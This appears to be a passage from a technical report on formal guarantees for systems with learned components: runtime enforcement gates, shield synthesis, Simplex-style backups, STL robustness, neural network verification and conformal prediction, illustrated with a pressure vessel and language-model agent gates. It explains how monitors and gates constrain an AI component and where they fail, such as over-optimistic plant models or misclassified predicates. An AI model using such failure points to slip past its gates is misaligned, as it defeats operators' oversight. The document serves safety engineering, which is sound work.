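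### What a gate can enforce

A gate has to prevent violations, not just detect them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the basic result on which policies a program can enforce by watching a system run. If the enforcer can only halt the system, it can enforce only safety properties. It has to decide from the trace so far whether the next action would make a violation certain, and no single action can make the violation of a liveness property certain. Halting can also violate a liveness property itself, since production would never resume if the vessel's controller were halted after a trip.

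On a physical plant, halting doesn't enforce every safety property either. R2 is a safety property, but the gate has to open the relief valve to meet it.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied enforcers that can suppress actions and insert new ones. According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), their work also introduced soundness and transparency, the two properties Ray requires of a gate, as tests of an enforcer. An enforcer that can both suppress and insert actions is called an edit automaton, and it can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues called infinite renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the trace so far would satisfy the property if it ended there. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), these include all safety properties, some liveness properties and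 some that are neither.

The rule that a shopping agent must issue a receipt for every charge, G(charge → F receipt), is a liveness property. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back each charge until the agent issues the receipt, then releasing both. If the agent never issues the receipt, the charge never goes through. R4 has the same form, but enforcing it this way on the vessel would be absurd, because the gate would have to delay a trip until production was ready to resume. The gate could instead insert a restart of its own, but that would violate R3.

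What a gate can enforce therefore depends on its power over each kind of event. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* distinguishes four kinds, which the vessel illustrates well:

| Kind of event | What the gate can do | On the vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllable | Block it or insert it | A command to an ordinary valve |
| Insertable | Insert it but not block it | Opening a relief valve that also has a spring to open it mechanically |
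| Suppressible | Block it but not insert it | An operator's reset, which the gate may ignore but must not fake |
| Observable | Only watch it | A rise in pressure |

Memory also limits what a gate can enforce. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) points out that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that finite automata can describe. This limit applies to plant controllers because their memory is fixed. A gate that had to hold back an unlimited number of actions while waiting for a condition would eventually run out of space.

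### Computing the gate as a game

With edit automata, someone has to work out by hand where the gate should suppress or insert an action, according to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018). Shield synthesis automates this step for safety properties. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the gate and its environment. At each step, the environment picks the next observation from those a model allows, and the gate picks an action. The gate loses if the trace ever violates the specification.

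The synthesis program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the gate can always avoid violating the specification, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that don't already violate the specification. It then removes any state in which every available action could lead to a state outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The finished shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in the winning region.

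The water tank shows why this is better than checking the current level. The tank holds 100 litres, and the level must stay below that. The open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, and the outflow may be zero. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The program computed this limit from a game with 602 states, and the designers never had to write it down.

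A shield for the vessel would derive the 90 bar trip point in the same way. If the specification requires only that the pressure stay below 100 bar, the program would calculate that waiting for one more reading could add 10 bar before the relief valve fully opens. The shield must therefore signal the valve at any reading of 90 bar or more.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to install a shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it fits the usual idea of a decision gate and works with a controller that is already trained. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

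If a post-posed shield is used during training, it has to stay in place afterwards, because the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions. This can happen even if training penalises the learner for each unsafe proposal. If the learner instead gets the reward for the shield's replacement action, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe ones.

The shield provably interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only when some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. It can still block many safe actions if the model is too cautious. For example, if the vessel's pressure actually rose by at most 2 bar/s, a trip point of 95 bar would be enough, and a shield based on the 4 bar/s model would trip the plant too early.

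An optimistic model is more dangerous. If the pressure can rise at 5 bar/s instead of the modelled limit of 4 bar/s, the gate could read 89.9 bar and wait, then read 92.4 bar half a second later and signal the valve. The pressure could then reach 102.4 bar. The proof does not rule this out, because the game counts any departure from the model as a win for the gate. Someone therefore has to establish the 4 bar/s limit by measurement or physics before the shield's guarantee applies to the real vessel.

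### Robustness in STL

The verdicts "true" and "false" hide how close a system came to failing. STL has a second set of definitions that give a number, called robustness. A positive value means that the record satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. Zero is the boundary and doesn't settle the question. The rules are:

- For p < c, the robustness is c − p, and for p ≥ c it is p − c.
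- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value over the period it covers, and F takes the largest.

Here is an invented record of one trip, with a reading every 0.5 s:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure (bar) | 88 | 89 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 86 | 82 |

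The robustness of G(p < 100) is the smallest value of 100 − p, which is 3 bar and occurs at 3.0 s. If every reading was wrong by less than 3 bar, the true pressures at the times of the readings would also satisfy the formula.

A formula with a deadline takes more work. Suppose the engineers also want the pressure to fall to 85 bar or below within 4 s of any reading of 90 bar or more: G(p ≥ 90 → F≤4s (p ≤ 85)). An "if … then" formula is true when its first part is false or its second part is true, so its robustness is the larger of 90 − p and the best value of 85 − p in the next 4 s. Only the first three readings have a full 4 s of record after them:

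| Time (s) | 90 − p | Best 85 − p within 4 s | Larger value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

The robustness over these three readings is 1 bar, the smallest of the values on the right. It comes from the reading at 0.5 s, before the trip. If that reading had been 90 bar instead of 89, the 4 s window would have started then, and the pressure would have fallen only to 86 bar within it. A true-or-false check would not have shown how narrow this margin was.

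Robustness in bar does not measure margins in time. The gate signals the relief valve at 1.0 s, and a valve that needs 2 s is fully open at 3.0 s, so the plant meets R2 with no time to spare. Formulas that mix quantities are also awkward, since a margin of 3 bar cannot be compared with a margin of 3% in valve opening until someone chooses a scale.

### From specification to monitor: FAME

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), a system that covers the whole path from written requirements to a running monitor. The silent failures in the title are confident but wrong outputs with no error message, such as when a pedestrian detector misses someone in the road. FAME monitors the neural network's inputs and outputs and doesn't try to prove anything about the network itself.

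Engineers start from a hazard analysis and write requirements with fixed templates. One template, "if C holds, then R must hold within a set time", has the same form as R2. They then try to cause violations in simulation, using sensor faults, bad weather and unfamiliar conditions, and adjust the thresholds. A program based on RTAMT, an open-source monitoring library, turns the STL formulas into a monitor in C or C++. The monitor stores only as much recent data as its longest time limit needs, and outputs a violation flag and the robustness.

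The flag is supposed to trigger a response that engineers have verified separately, such as an emergency stop, a switch to a simpler controller or a reduction in speed. That response would make FAME a decision gate. FAME also logs each violation so engineers can retrain the network or correct the specification.

Yang and Wang tested the monitor with YOLOv4, an image-recognition network, in the driving simulator CARLA. They required YOLOv4 to detect a pedestrian within 30 m ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

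The network failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one case, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 s, and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking at close range had disappeared. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the network needed.

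The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 3.6% per scenario. That limit would be far too high for a car that meets thousands of such situations a year, so the test is too small to show that the monitor would be tolerable on the road. The same method puts the detection rate between roughly 79% and 99%.

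In both missed cases, the network classified the pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. In a simulator, a program can check this rule because it has access to the pedestrians' actual positions. A monitor in a car doesn't, so it would need a second source of information, such as radar or another detector.

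The results also cover only detection, not how often the car would have stopped in time after an alarm. That depends on how long the monitor takes to decide and on the car's braking distance. Yang and Wang tested the generated code by comparing its output with a separate evaluation of the same formulas, which does not prove the code correct.

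## What can be proved when a learned component is in the loop?

Engineers can prove the most when they assume the learned component could output anything and prove that the gate, the backup and the plant stay safe regardless. They can also prove facts about a neural network, alone or together with the plant it controls, but mostly for small networks or narrow ranges of conditions. Where none of this is practical, they can sometimes justify an upper limit on the probability of failure.

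### Proof around the component

Lui Sha described the standard design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too hard to verify fully, with a simple one that engineers can verify. Decision logic lets the complex controller run the plant as long as the simple one could still take over safely. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The monitor, switch and recovery function in ASTM F3269 follow the same pattern.

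The decision logic has to switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Sha finds the limit with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. If the function starts below a certain value, it stays below it. The states where the function is below that value form a recovery region, and the switch has to happen before the plant leaves that region.

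For the vessel, recovery means opening the relief valve. At 95 bar it would be too late, because the pressure could reach 103 bar before the valve was fully open. The 90 bar threshold allows for both the 0.5 s between readings and the 2 s the valve needs:

100 − 4 × (0.5 + 2) = 90 bar

In general, the threshold is L − r × (s + v), where L is the pressure rating, r is the fastest rate at which the pressure can rise, s is the time between readings and v is the time the valve takes to open. The threshold would fall to 86 bar if the valve took 1 s longer to open, and would rise to 91 bar if the pressure were read twice as often.

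Nothing in the formula describes the optimiser. The proof holds for a good optimiser, a bad one, or one that an attacker has replaced, provided that it can act only through the gate. Its other premises are:

- The readings are exact and arrive every 0.5 s.
- The gate's program works as designed and adds no delay.
- The valve opens within 2 s and then stops the rise.
- The pressure never rises faster than 4 bar/s, whatever commands the gate passes.

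The last premise is easy to get wrong because it must also hold for combinations of commands that the optimiser has never issued. If the engineers took the figure of 4 bar/s from last year's operating logs, it might reflect the commands the old optimiser issued rather than the physical limit of the plant. A retrained optimiser could then violate the premise, even though the proof was supposed to cover any optimiser.

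Suppose the pressure can actually rise at 6 bar/s. If the gate reads 89.9 bar and waits for the next reading, the pressure could reach 104.9 bar before the valve is open. The engineers would have to lower the threshold to 100 − 6 × 2.5 = 85 bar, or keep it at 90 bar and use a valve that opens in about 1.17 s.

Researchers have used this kind of proof on more complicated systems. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a systematic review of 46 studies, describes a 2022 study by Cofer and colleagues of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses a neural network. A monitor checks the network's flight plan, and decision logic selects a backup plan if necessary. Cofer's team generated the logic's code from a formal specification and produced a proof at each step. Adelt and colleagues (2021) wrote a contract that lists the actions a learned agent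 may take in each state. They proved that the system is safe with any agent that follows the contract, and used monitors to check that their own agent followed it.

A 2021 system by Hunt and colleagues replaces each unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one, and has a similar proof. The proof holds for any controller, but it assumes that a learned detector correctly finds the positions of objects in images, because the gate relies on those positions.

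This is also the most practical kind of proof for language-model agents, because the size of the model doesn't matter. A proof that a gate never lets a share sale through without a recorded approval would hold for any model, provided that every sale goes through the gate and the model can't forge the approval record.

### Proof about the network alone

An input-output property states that for every input in a given set, the network's output is in another given set. R1 could be written as the property that the vessel's optimiser never proposes a command that reduces outflow whenever the pressure reading is above 80 bar. If the engineers could prove this, the gate would never have to enforce R1. They couldn't prove R2 this way, because it depends on how the relief valve behaves over time.

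Many verification tools are designed for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If we know which neurons have positive sums, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A solver writes the network and the opposite of the desired property as constraints, then looks for an input that meets them all. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of positive and zero outputs, far too many to check one at a time.

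Bound propagation avoids most of these patterns by calculating a range for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, which output ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5). The network's output y is the first minus the second, and the aim is to prove that y is always below 0.8.

1. Over the whole range, the first neuron is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, so y is between −0.5 and 1. This doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either.
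2. The tool splits the range at x = 0.5. In the lower half, the first neuron is at most 0.5 and the second is 0, so y is at most 0.5. In the upper half, the calculated range for y is 0 to 1, which is still inconclusive.
3. The tool splits the upper half at x = 0.75. In both parts, y is between 0.25 and 0.75, which completes the proof.

The true maximum of y is 0.5. The calculated ranges are too wide because the method pairs the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other, although both depend on the same x. Better tools keep a linear formula for each neuron as well as a range. In the upper half, both neurons have positive sums, so subtracting their formulas gives y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, and the second split is unnecessary.

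#### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early landmark in neural network verification. It extended the simplex algorithm (unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture), a standard method for linear constraints, to handle ReLU neurons. It split a neuron into its positive and zero cases only when necessary.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

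Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the competition, tools had 116 s for each of 186 checks. Three of the 13 tools solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware presumably accounts for part of the improvement.

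The best results on some of the other tasks give an idea of the limits:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Database and video-streaming functions | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
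| Generating an image and estimating distance from it | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

A network with tens of millions of parameters but only a few inputs can be easier to verify than one with 3 million parameters. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) similarly wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that verification methods were limited either by the number of neurons or by the number of inputs that could vary. The vessel's optimiser might have a few dozen inputs, which would make it a better candidate for verification than a camera-based person detector.

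The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition. That rate may not hold for a new network, because the people who proposed the tasks had to fit them into a six-hour time budget, and some also removed tasks that were too easy.

The image tasks also cover only tiny changes to particular images. One classifier in the competition got 83.5% of its test images right. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar classifier got 57.2% right, and α,β-CROWN could prove this for 35.5% of the images with changes of up to 8 steps. Both networks had been trained to make such proofs easier.

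The National Academies concluded in 2025 that methods for proving robustness do not scale to large, deep networks. That still seems right for full-size vision systems and language models, although the methods can now handle larger networks than before.

A proof also depends on the verification tool being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from one tool and 58 from another, but only one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. That is encouraging, but an assessor would have more reason to trust a tool whose proofs a small independent program could check. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce such proofs.

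#### Learned checks inside a gate

Network verification can also apply to a learned part of a tool-call gate. One competition task uses small classifiers that recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers take several versions of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting points in 30-dimensional space, and ask whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

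Two tools solved all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. The proofs cover the classifier but not the language model that produces its input numbers, so a new wording sent to the gate could fall outside the verified box. Some counterexamples may also be points that no real sentence would produce.

A proof that covers only some of a system's states can still be useful. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a 2021 study in which Genin and colleagues divided the possible states of a collision-avoidance system into small cubes. For each cube, they used a solver to try to prove that the network's commands were always within safe limits. Engineers could use the results in a gate that lets the network act in the proven cubes and switches to a backup elsewhere.

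### Proof about the closed loop

Even if every command from a controller looks acceptable on its own, a sequence of them could lead to danger. A closed-loop proof therefore includes the plant. It starts with a set of possible initial states and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate every command the network could give from the current set of states.
2. Use the equations of the plant to calculate every state that those commands could lead to by the next decision.
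3. Check whether any of these states, or any state on the way, is unsafe.

These sets are usually too complicated to calculate exactly, so tools use simpler sets that are guaranteed to contain them. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the plant is safe. If it does contain unsafe states, the plant may be unsafe, or the set may just be too large.

Suppose the vessel starts between 70 and 72 bar, and at each step the controller lowers the pressure by half of its excess over 70 bar. After one step, the true range is 70 to 71 bar. But a tool that treats the pressure and the reduction as independent allows any reduction from 0 to 1 bar at any starting pressure, so it calculates a range of 69 to 72 bar. The width of the calculated range grows by half at each step, while that of the true range halves. After ten steps, the calculated range is about 12 to 128 bar, although the true pressure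 has stayed between 70 and 72 bar throughout.

More advanced tools limit this error by recording how the quantities depend on one another. Some use zonotopes, shapes defined by shared sources of variation. Others use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error range. The tools can also split the initial set into smaller pieces, but this takes more computing.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest annual comparison of such tools, which applied four of them to 12 problems. The problems show the scale on which researchers are working:

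- In a cruise-control problem, the controller has five layers of 20 neurons and decides every 0.1 s. The tool has to show that the car keeps a safe distance for 5 s after the car in front starts to brake. The car's initial speed is between 30 and 30.2 m/s.
- In a steering problem, the controller has one layer of 500 neurons, and the vehicle has to reach a small target area within 10 s. The initial position varies by only 0.05 in each direction.
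- In an aircraft problem, nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each take turns to give advice on climbing or descending.

These results cover small controllers over short periods, from narrow starting conditions. A real cruise control would need proofs for many other speeds, distances and situations. The tools have improved steadily, however. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded speed-ups of up to ten times among returning tools. The 2026 comparison reused the previous year's problems, which makes improvements in the tools easier to see but doesn't test them on larger systems.

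The tools don't all analyse quite the same system either. One of the four, immrax, treats the controller as if it reacted continuously, although the problems specify decisions at separate times. On the vessel, the 0.5 s between readings takes up 2 bar of the safety margin, so a proof that ignored it would overstate that margin.

Engineers can avoid the time limit by proving that the system never leaves a set of safe states. They need to show that every state in the set is safe and that the controller's next command from any of those states keeps the system in the set. The system then stays safe for as long as the model is accurate. Engineers can train a second neural network to describe such a set and use a network verifier to check both conditions.

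VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 tasks of this type, with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples to six. Another 80 tasks concerned whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and two tools solved them all. But a neural network also modeled the drone's physics in those tasks, so the proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that this model is accurate.

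### Probabilistic guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods can't give absolute guarantees for realistic learned systems, so engineers should aim for provable statistical ones. A conventional program could be free of faults, but they point out that failures in a learned model are too easy to find for perfection to be a realistic hope.

They measure the network's error as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This is the sum of P(x) over every input x for which N(x) ≠ f(x), where N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the correct answer and P(x) is the probability of x in use. They note that this equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. A test error rate can therefore support a SIL claim only if each kind of input is as common in the test as in use.

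#### Probabilistic model checking

A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state, whereas an ordinary one checks only whether it can. The tool combines the probabilities that the model gives for each change from one state to the next.

Suppose the vessel's engineers replace the pressure sensor with a learned estimator and lower the trip point to 88 bar. The gate can then miss one reading, because 88 + 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 100, and fails only if the estimator is too low on two readings in a row. If each estimate has a 1% chance of being too low, and the errors are independent, the probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the average error rate is still 1% but one low estimate is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Considering only this cause of failure, the first figure is in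 the SIL 3 band and the second is in the SIL 2 band.

Real models have many more states, but they rest on the same premises, that the model includes the relevant states and that its probabilities are right. Some choices, such as the optimiser's commands, can be left open. The tool then calculates the highest probability of failure that any sequence of those choices could produce. This combines a probabilistic model of the equipment with an arbitrary controller.

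To get a result for one particular controller, engineers can connect the actual network to the model. Newcomb and Ochoa report that Gros and colleagues (2022) queried the network for an action whenever the model reached a decision, then estimated the probability of failure from simulated runs. This works with networks of any size because it doesn't require analyzing their internals, but the result is a statistical estimate and depends on the model of the surroundings.

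#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors from past runs to set a margin for the next one, and it needs no model of the plant. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lars Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) applies it to STL robustness, which measures how close a record comes to violating a formula.

Suppose a learned predictor forecasts the vessel's pressure over the next 5 s. The gate uses the forecast to calculate the robustness of "pressure stays below 100 bar", which is the smallest predicted gap between the pressure and 100 bar. The engineers collect 99 calibration runs that they did not use in training. For each run, they subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness, so a result of 2 bar means the forecast was 2 bar too optimistic.

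They then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For a 5% error rate, they take the error in position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 3 bar. In a new run, there is at least a 95% chance that actual robustness will be no more than 3 bar below the forecast. If the forecast is 5 bar, this lower bound is 2 bar. If the forecast is 2.5 bar, the lower bound is negative, so the gate should trip.

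If the new run is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined list ordered from smallest to largest. It has a 5% probability of landing in one of the last five places, and so of exceeding the 95th calibration error. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the predictor or the optimiser, or on how well the predictor performs. A bad predictor only makes the margin wider.

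The engineers need at least 19 calibration runs for a 5% error rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With a 5% error rate, the 95% success rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs they might have collected, so the true rate for any one set can be lower. More runs reduce this variation. With 99 runs, about one set in 20 gives a true success rate below 91%.

The guarantee also covers only one forecast, made at a fixed point in each run. The vessel's gate would make 172,800 forecasts a day, and the engineers would need a stricter calculation to cover them all. Even for a single forecast, a 5% chance of error is high for a safety function, since as a probability of failure on demand it would be in the SIL 1 band.

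The main premise is that new runs resemble the calibration runs. More precisely, the 99 calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If the calibration runs come from a simulator, the guarantee applies to the simulator. Retraining the optimiser can also break the premise, because the new version may take the plant into situations that were rare in the calibration runs.

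### Where researchers have tried these methods

Newcomb and Ochoa's review covers 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. Of these, 27 belong to three categories that deal mainly with the network itself: 12 calculate the range of possible outputs, 11 use logic solvers and four use integer programming. Another nine use model checking and seven use runtime verification. The remaining three categories, with one study each, are shielding, control barrier functions (which give each state a safety score) and estimates of the risk of extreme outcomes.

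Sixteen studies concern neural controllers or reinforcement-learning policies, and five concern perception. Only one concerns chatbots, and its monitor checks whether a conversation follows a set protocol, relying on another component to turn each message into structured data. Newcomb and Ochoa identify language models without such a component as a research gap.

The review also found that the studies used small or medium-sized networks, and that many had no validation in real-world conditions. Only seven of the 46 fully discussed their limitations. The review probably understates the use of gates, because it excluded security research and any paper that didn't mention testing or traditional verification. But like the competition results, its findings suggest that researchers have many ways to verify a small network and much less experience with complete systems in service.

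| Guarantee | Main premises | Size of system so far | What retraining invalidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plant stays safe whatever the component does | Correct gate, backup and sensor; limits on the plant that hold for every command | A component of any size, if the plant has a manageable model | Nothing, unless a premise depended on the old component's behaviour |
| The network's outputs stay within limits for a set of inputs | Correct property, input set and verification tool | All 186 ACAS Xu checks; some networks with millions of parameters, mostly with few inputs or small changes to them | The whole proof |
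| The network and plant together stay safe or reach a target | Accurate plant model; initial states within the set | Competition problems with about 100 to 500 neurons and periods of 5 to 20 s; proofs without a time limit for up to six state variables | The whole proof |
| Probabilistic model checking: failure is no more likely than a calculated figure | Complete model with correct probabilities | A network of any size if the tool only queries it; the number of states limits exact calculation | Every probability that depends on the component |
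| Conformal prediction: the error stays within a margin with a chosen probability | New runs resemble the calibration runs | A component of any size, given enough runs | The calibration, so the engineers need new runs |

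## What does such a proof leave open?

A proof about a gate shows only that a model satisfies a formula. The gate's sensors and classifiers may still be wrong, the formula may not express what the engineers wanted, and the running program may not compute the same numbers as the model. The proof also stops applying once the plant changes in a way that breaks its premises. Some of these gaps are easy to close, but engineers can usually only narrow the worst ones, mistaken specifications and learned classifiers.

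### Predicates that a classifier decides

Applying a formula to a real system requires a way to determine which predicates are true at each moment. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method, a labelling function, which takes the state of the system and returns the predicates that hold in it. For the vessel, part of this function compares the pressure reading with a threshold, and at 84 bar "high" is true. Anyone can check that comparison, so the only remaining doubt is whether the pressure transmitter is accurate.

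Suppose a robot arm beside the vessel has the rule G(person → ¬move), which stops it from moving while a person is in its zone. A neural network that processes camera images has to replace the labelling function, and its output is the predicate "detected". A model checker can prove G(detected → ¬move) for the gate's program, but that formula has "detected" in place of "person". If the network misses someone in the zone, the arm can move while the proven formula still holds.

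*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) includes perception errors in the formal model. It analyses TaxiNet, an experimental system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off, and a controller steers accordingly. The camera and the network are too complex to model directly, so the paper replaces both with confusion matrices, which record how often the network reported each possible position for each true position on a representative set of images. A probabilistic model checker can combine these frequencies with a model of the aircraft's movement to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

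A much smaller version, with invented numbers, shows the calculation. Suppose the aircraft has drifted into the left third of the taxiway. There the network outputs "left" for 95% of images, "centre" for 4% and "right" for 1%. After "left", the controller steers back to the centre. After "centre", it goes straight on and the aircraft stays in the left third. After "right", it steers further left, off the taxiway. If p is the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway before it regains the centre, then

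p = 0.01 + 0.04p

because an output of "centre" puts the aircraft back where it started. This gives p = 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. If fog changed the three percentages to 90, 5 and 5, p would be 0.05/0.95, or just over 5%.

The two cases use the same controller and mathematics but different images, so the result applies to a real airport only if the team's images resemble what the camera will see there. The calculation also draws a new error for each image, whereas real errors can persist from one image to the next, as they did when low sun blinded the camera in Yang and Wang's driving tests.

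Păsăreanu's team added run-time guards, which analyse the network's behaviour on each image and flag those it is likely to misjudge. In a factory it is often simpler to change the predicate. A laser scanner can stop the arm when anything enters the zone, so the labelling function becomes a comparison of distances again. The arm will then also stop for a stray pallet, which is a false block. Such stops are usually acceptable inside a fenced zone, but not on the road, where a car can't brake for every plastic bag.

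### Policy terms that need a judge

Written policies raise the same problem. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but whether a conflict is "material" is a matter of judgment. A program that decided this by searching for certain words would certify compliance that nobody had assessed.

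Rhodes calls a predicate decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. The term is used by analogy with computability theory and doesn't imply that other predicates are undecidable in Turing's sense. The study broke written rules down into single predicates and found that about a third needed judgment: 78 of the 231 from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and 24 of the 73 from the rules of an operational AI agent. A language model assigned these reference labels, so the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure than "about a third".

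The study's main question was whether language models can do this sorting themselves. Four models labelled 832 predicates from six sources. On clear cases they agreed almost perfectly, with κ between 0.92 and 0.99, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. On the regulatory text κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 predicates decidable while Llama 3.1 called 145. The order reversed on the agent's rules, where GPT-4o called 62 of 73 decidable and Llama called 48, so a company may not be able to solve the problem by picking the more cautious model.

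On the agent's rules, all four models tended to classify predicates that needed judgment as decidable. GPT-4o did so for 71% of them. Rhodes suggests that such rules look mechanical because they mention fields like "customer_consent_logged". For a gate, this is the more dangerous error, because a predicate sent to ordinary code never reaches a reviewer. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making them more accurate.

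Rhodes's remedy, COVER, uses a unanimous vote only to nominate a predicate as decidable, because such votes were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% on the agent's rules. COVER then writes the actual check and tests it. The check must read only fields that the agent can't alter, it must respond when a tester changes those fields, and its result must stay the same when the record is reworded. These tests reject most of the wrongly nominated predicates, along with some that really are decidable.

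The four models are old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse on the agent's rules, labelling 92% of judgments decidable. The unreliable reference labels are a bigger worry. A person independently sorted 53 of the FINRA rules, and agreement was again low (κ of 0.34 to 0.48). This supports the result on regulatory text but not the result on the agent's rules, which depends on only 24 predicates.

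Rhodes argues that people can't sort out which predicates need judgment because the task recurs for every action an agent takes. That seems overstated. Whether a predicate needs judgment is a property of the rule, as Rhodes also insists, so a firm can sort each rule once. Sorting a few thousand rules would be a lot of work, but feasible. The firm could then have an employee decide whether each conflict is material and record the answer, and prove that every conflict marked material is disclosed within three business days: G((conflict ∧ marked_material) → F≤3d disclosed). The proof would cover what happens after the employee's decision, but not whether the decision was right.

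### Formulas that mean something else

Few plant engineers or compliance officers write temporal logic, so developers increasingly have language models translate requirements into it. Dantas and colleagues collected accuracy figures for such translations, which range from 44.4% to 86.11% for LTL. Both figures match results in *nl2spec* (2023), by Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, which tested Codex, an early OpenAI model, on a single set of 36 requirements. Codex translated 16 correctly without help and 31 after a person had corrected its translations of parts of each sentence. The range therefore mostly shows how much human help improved the accuracy of one model, which is now long out of date.

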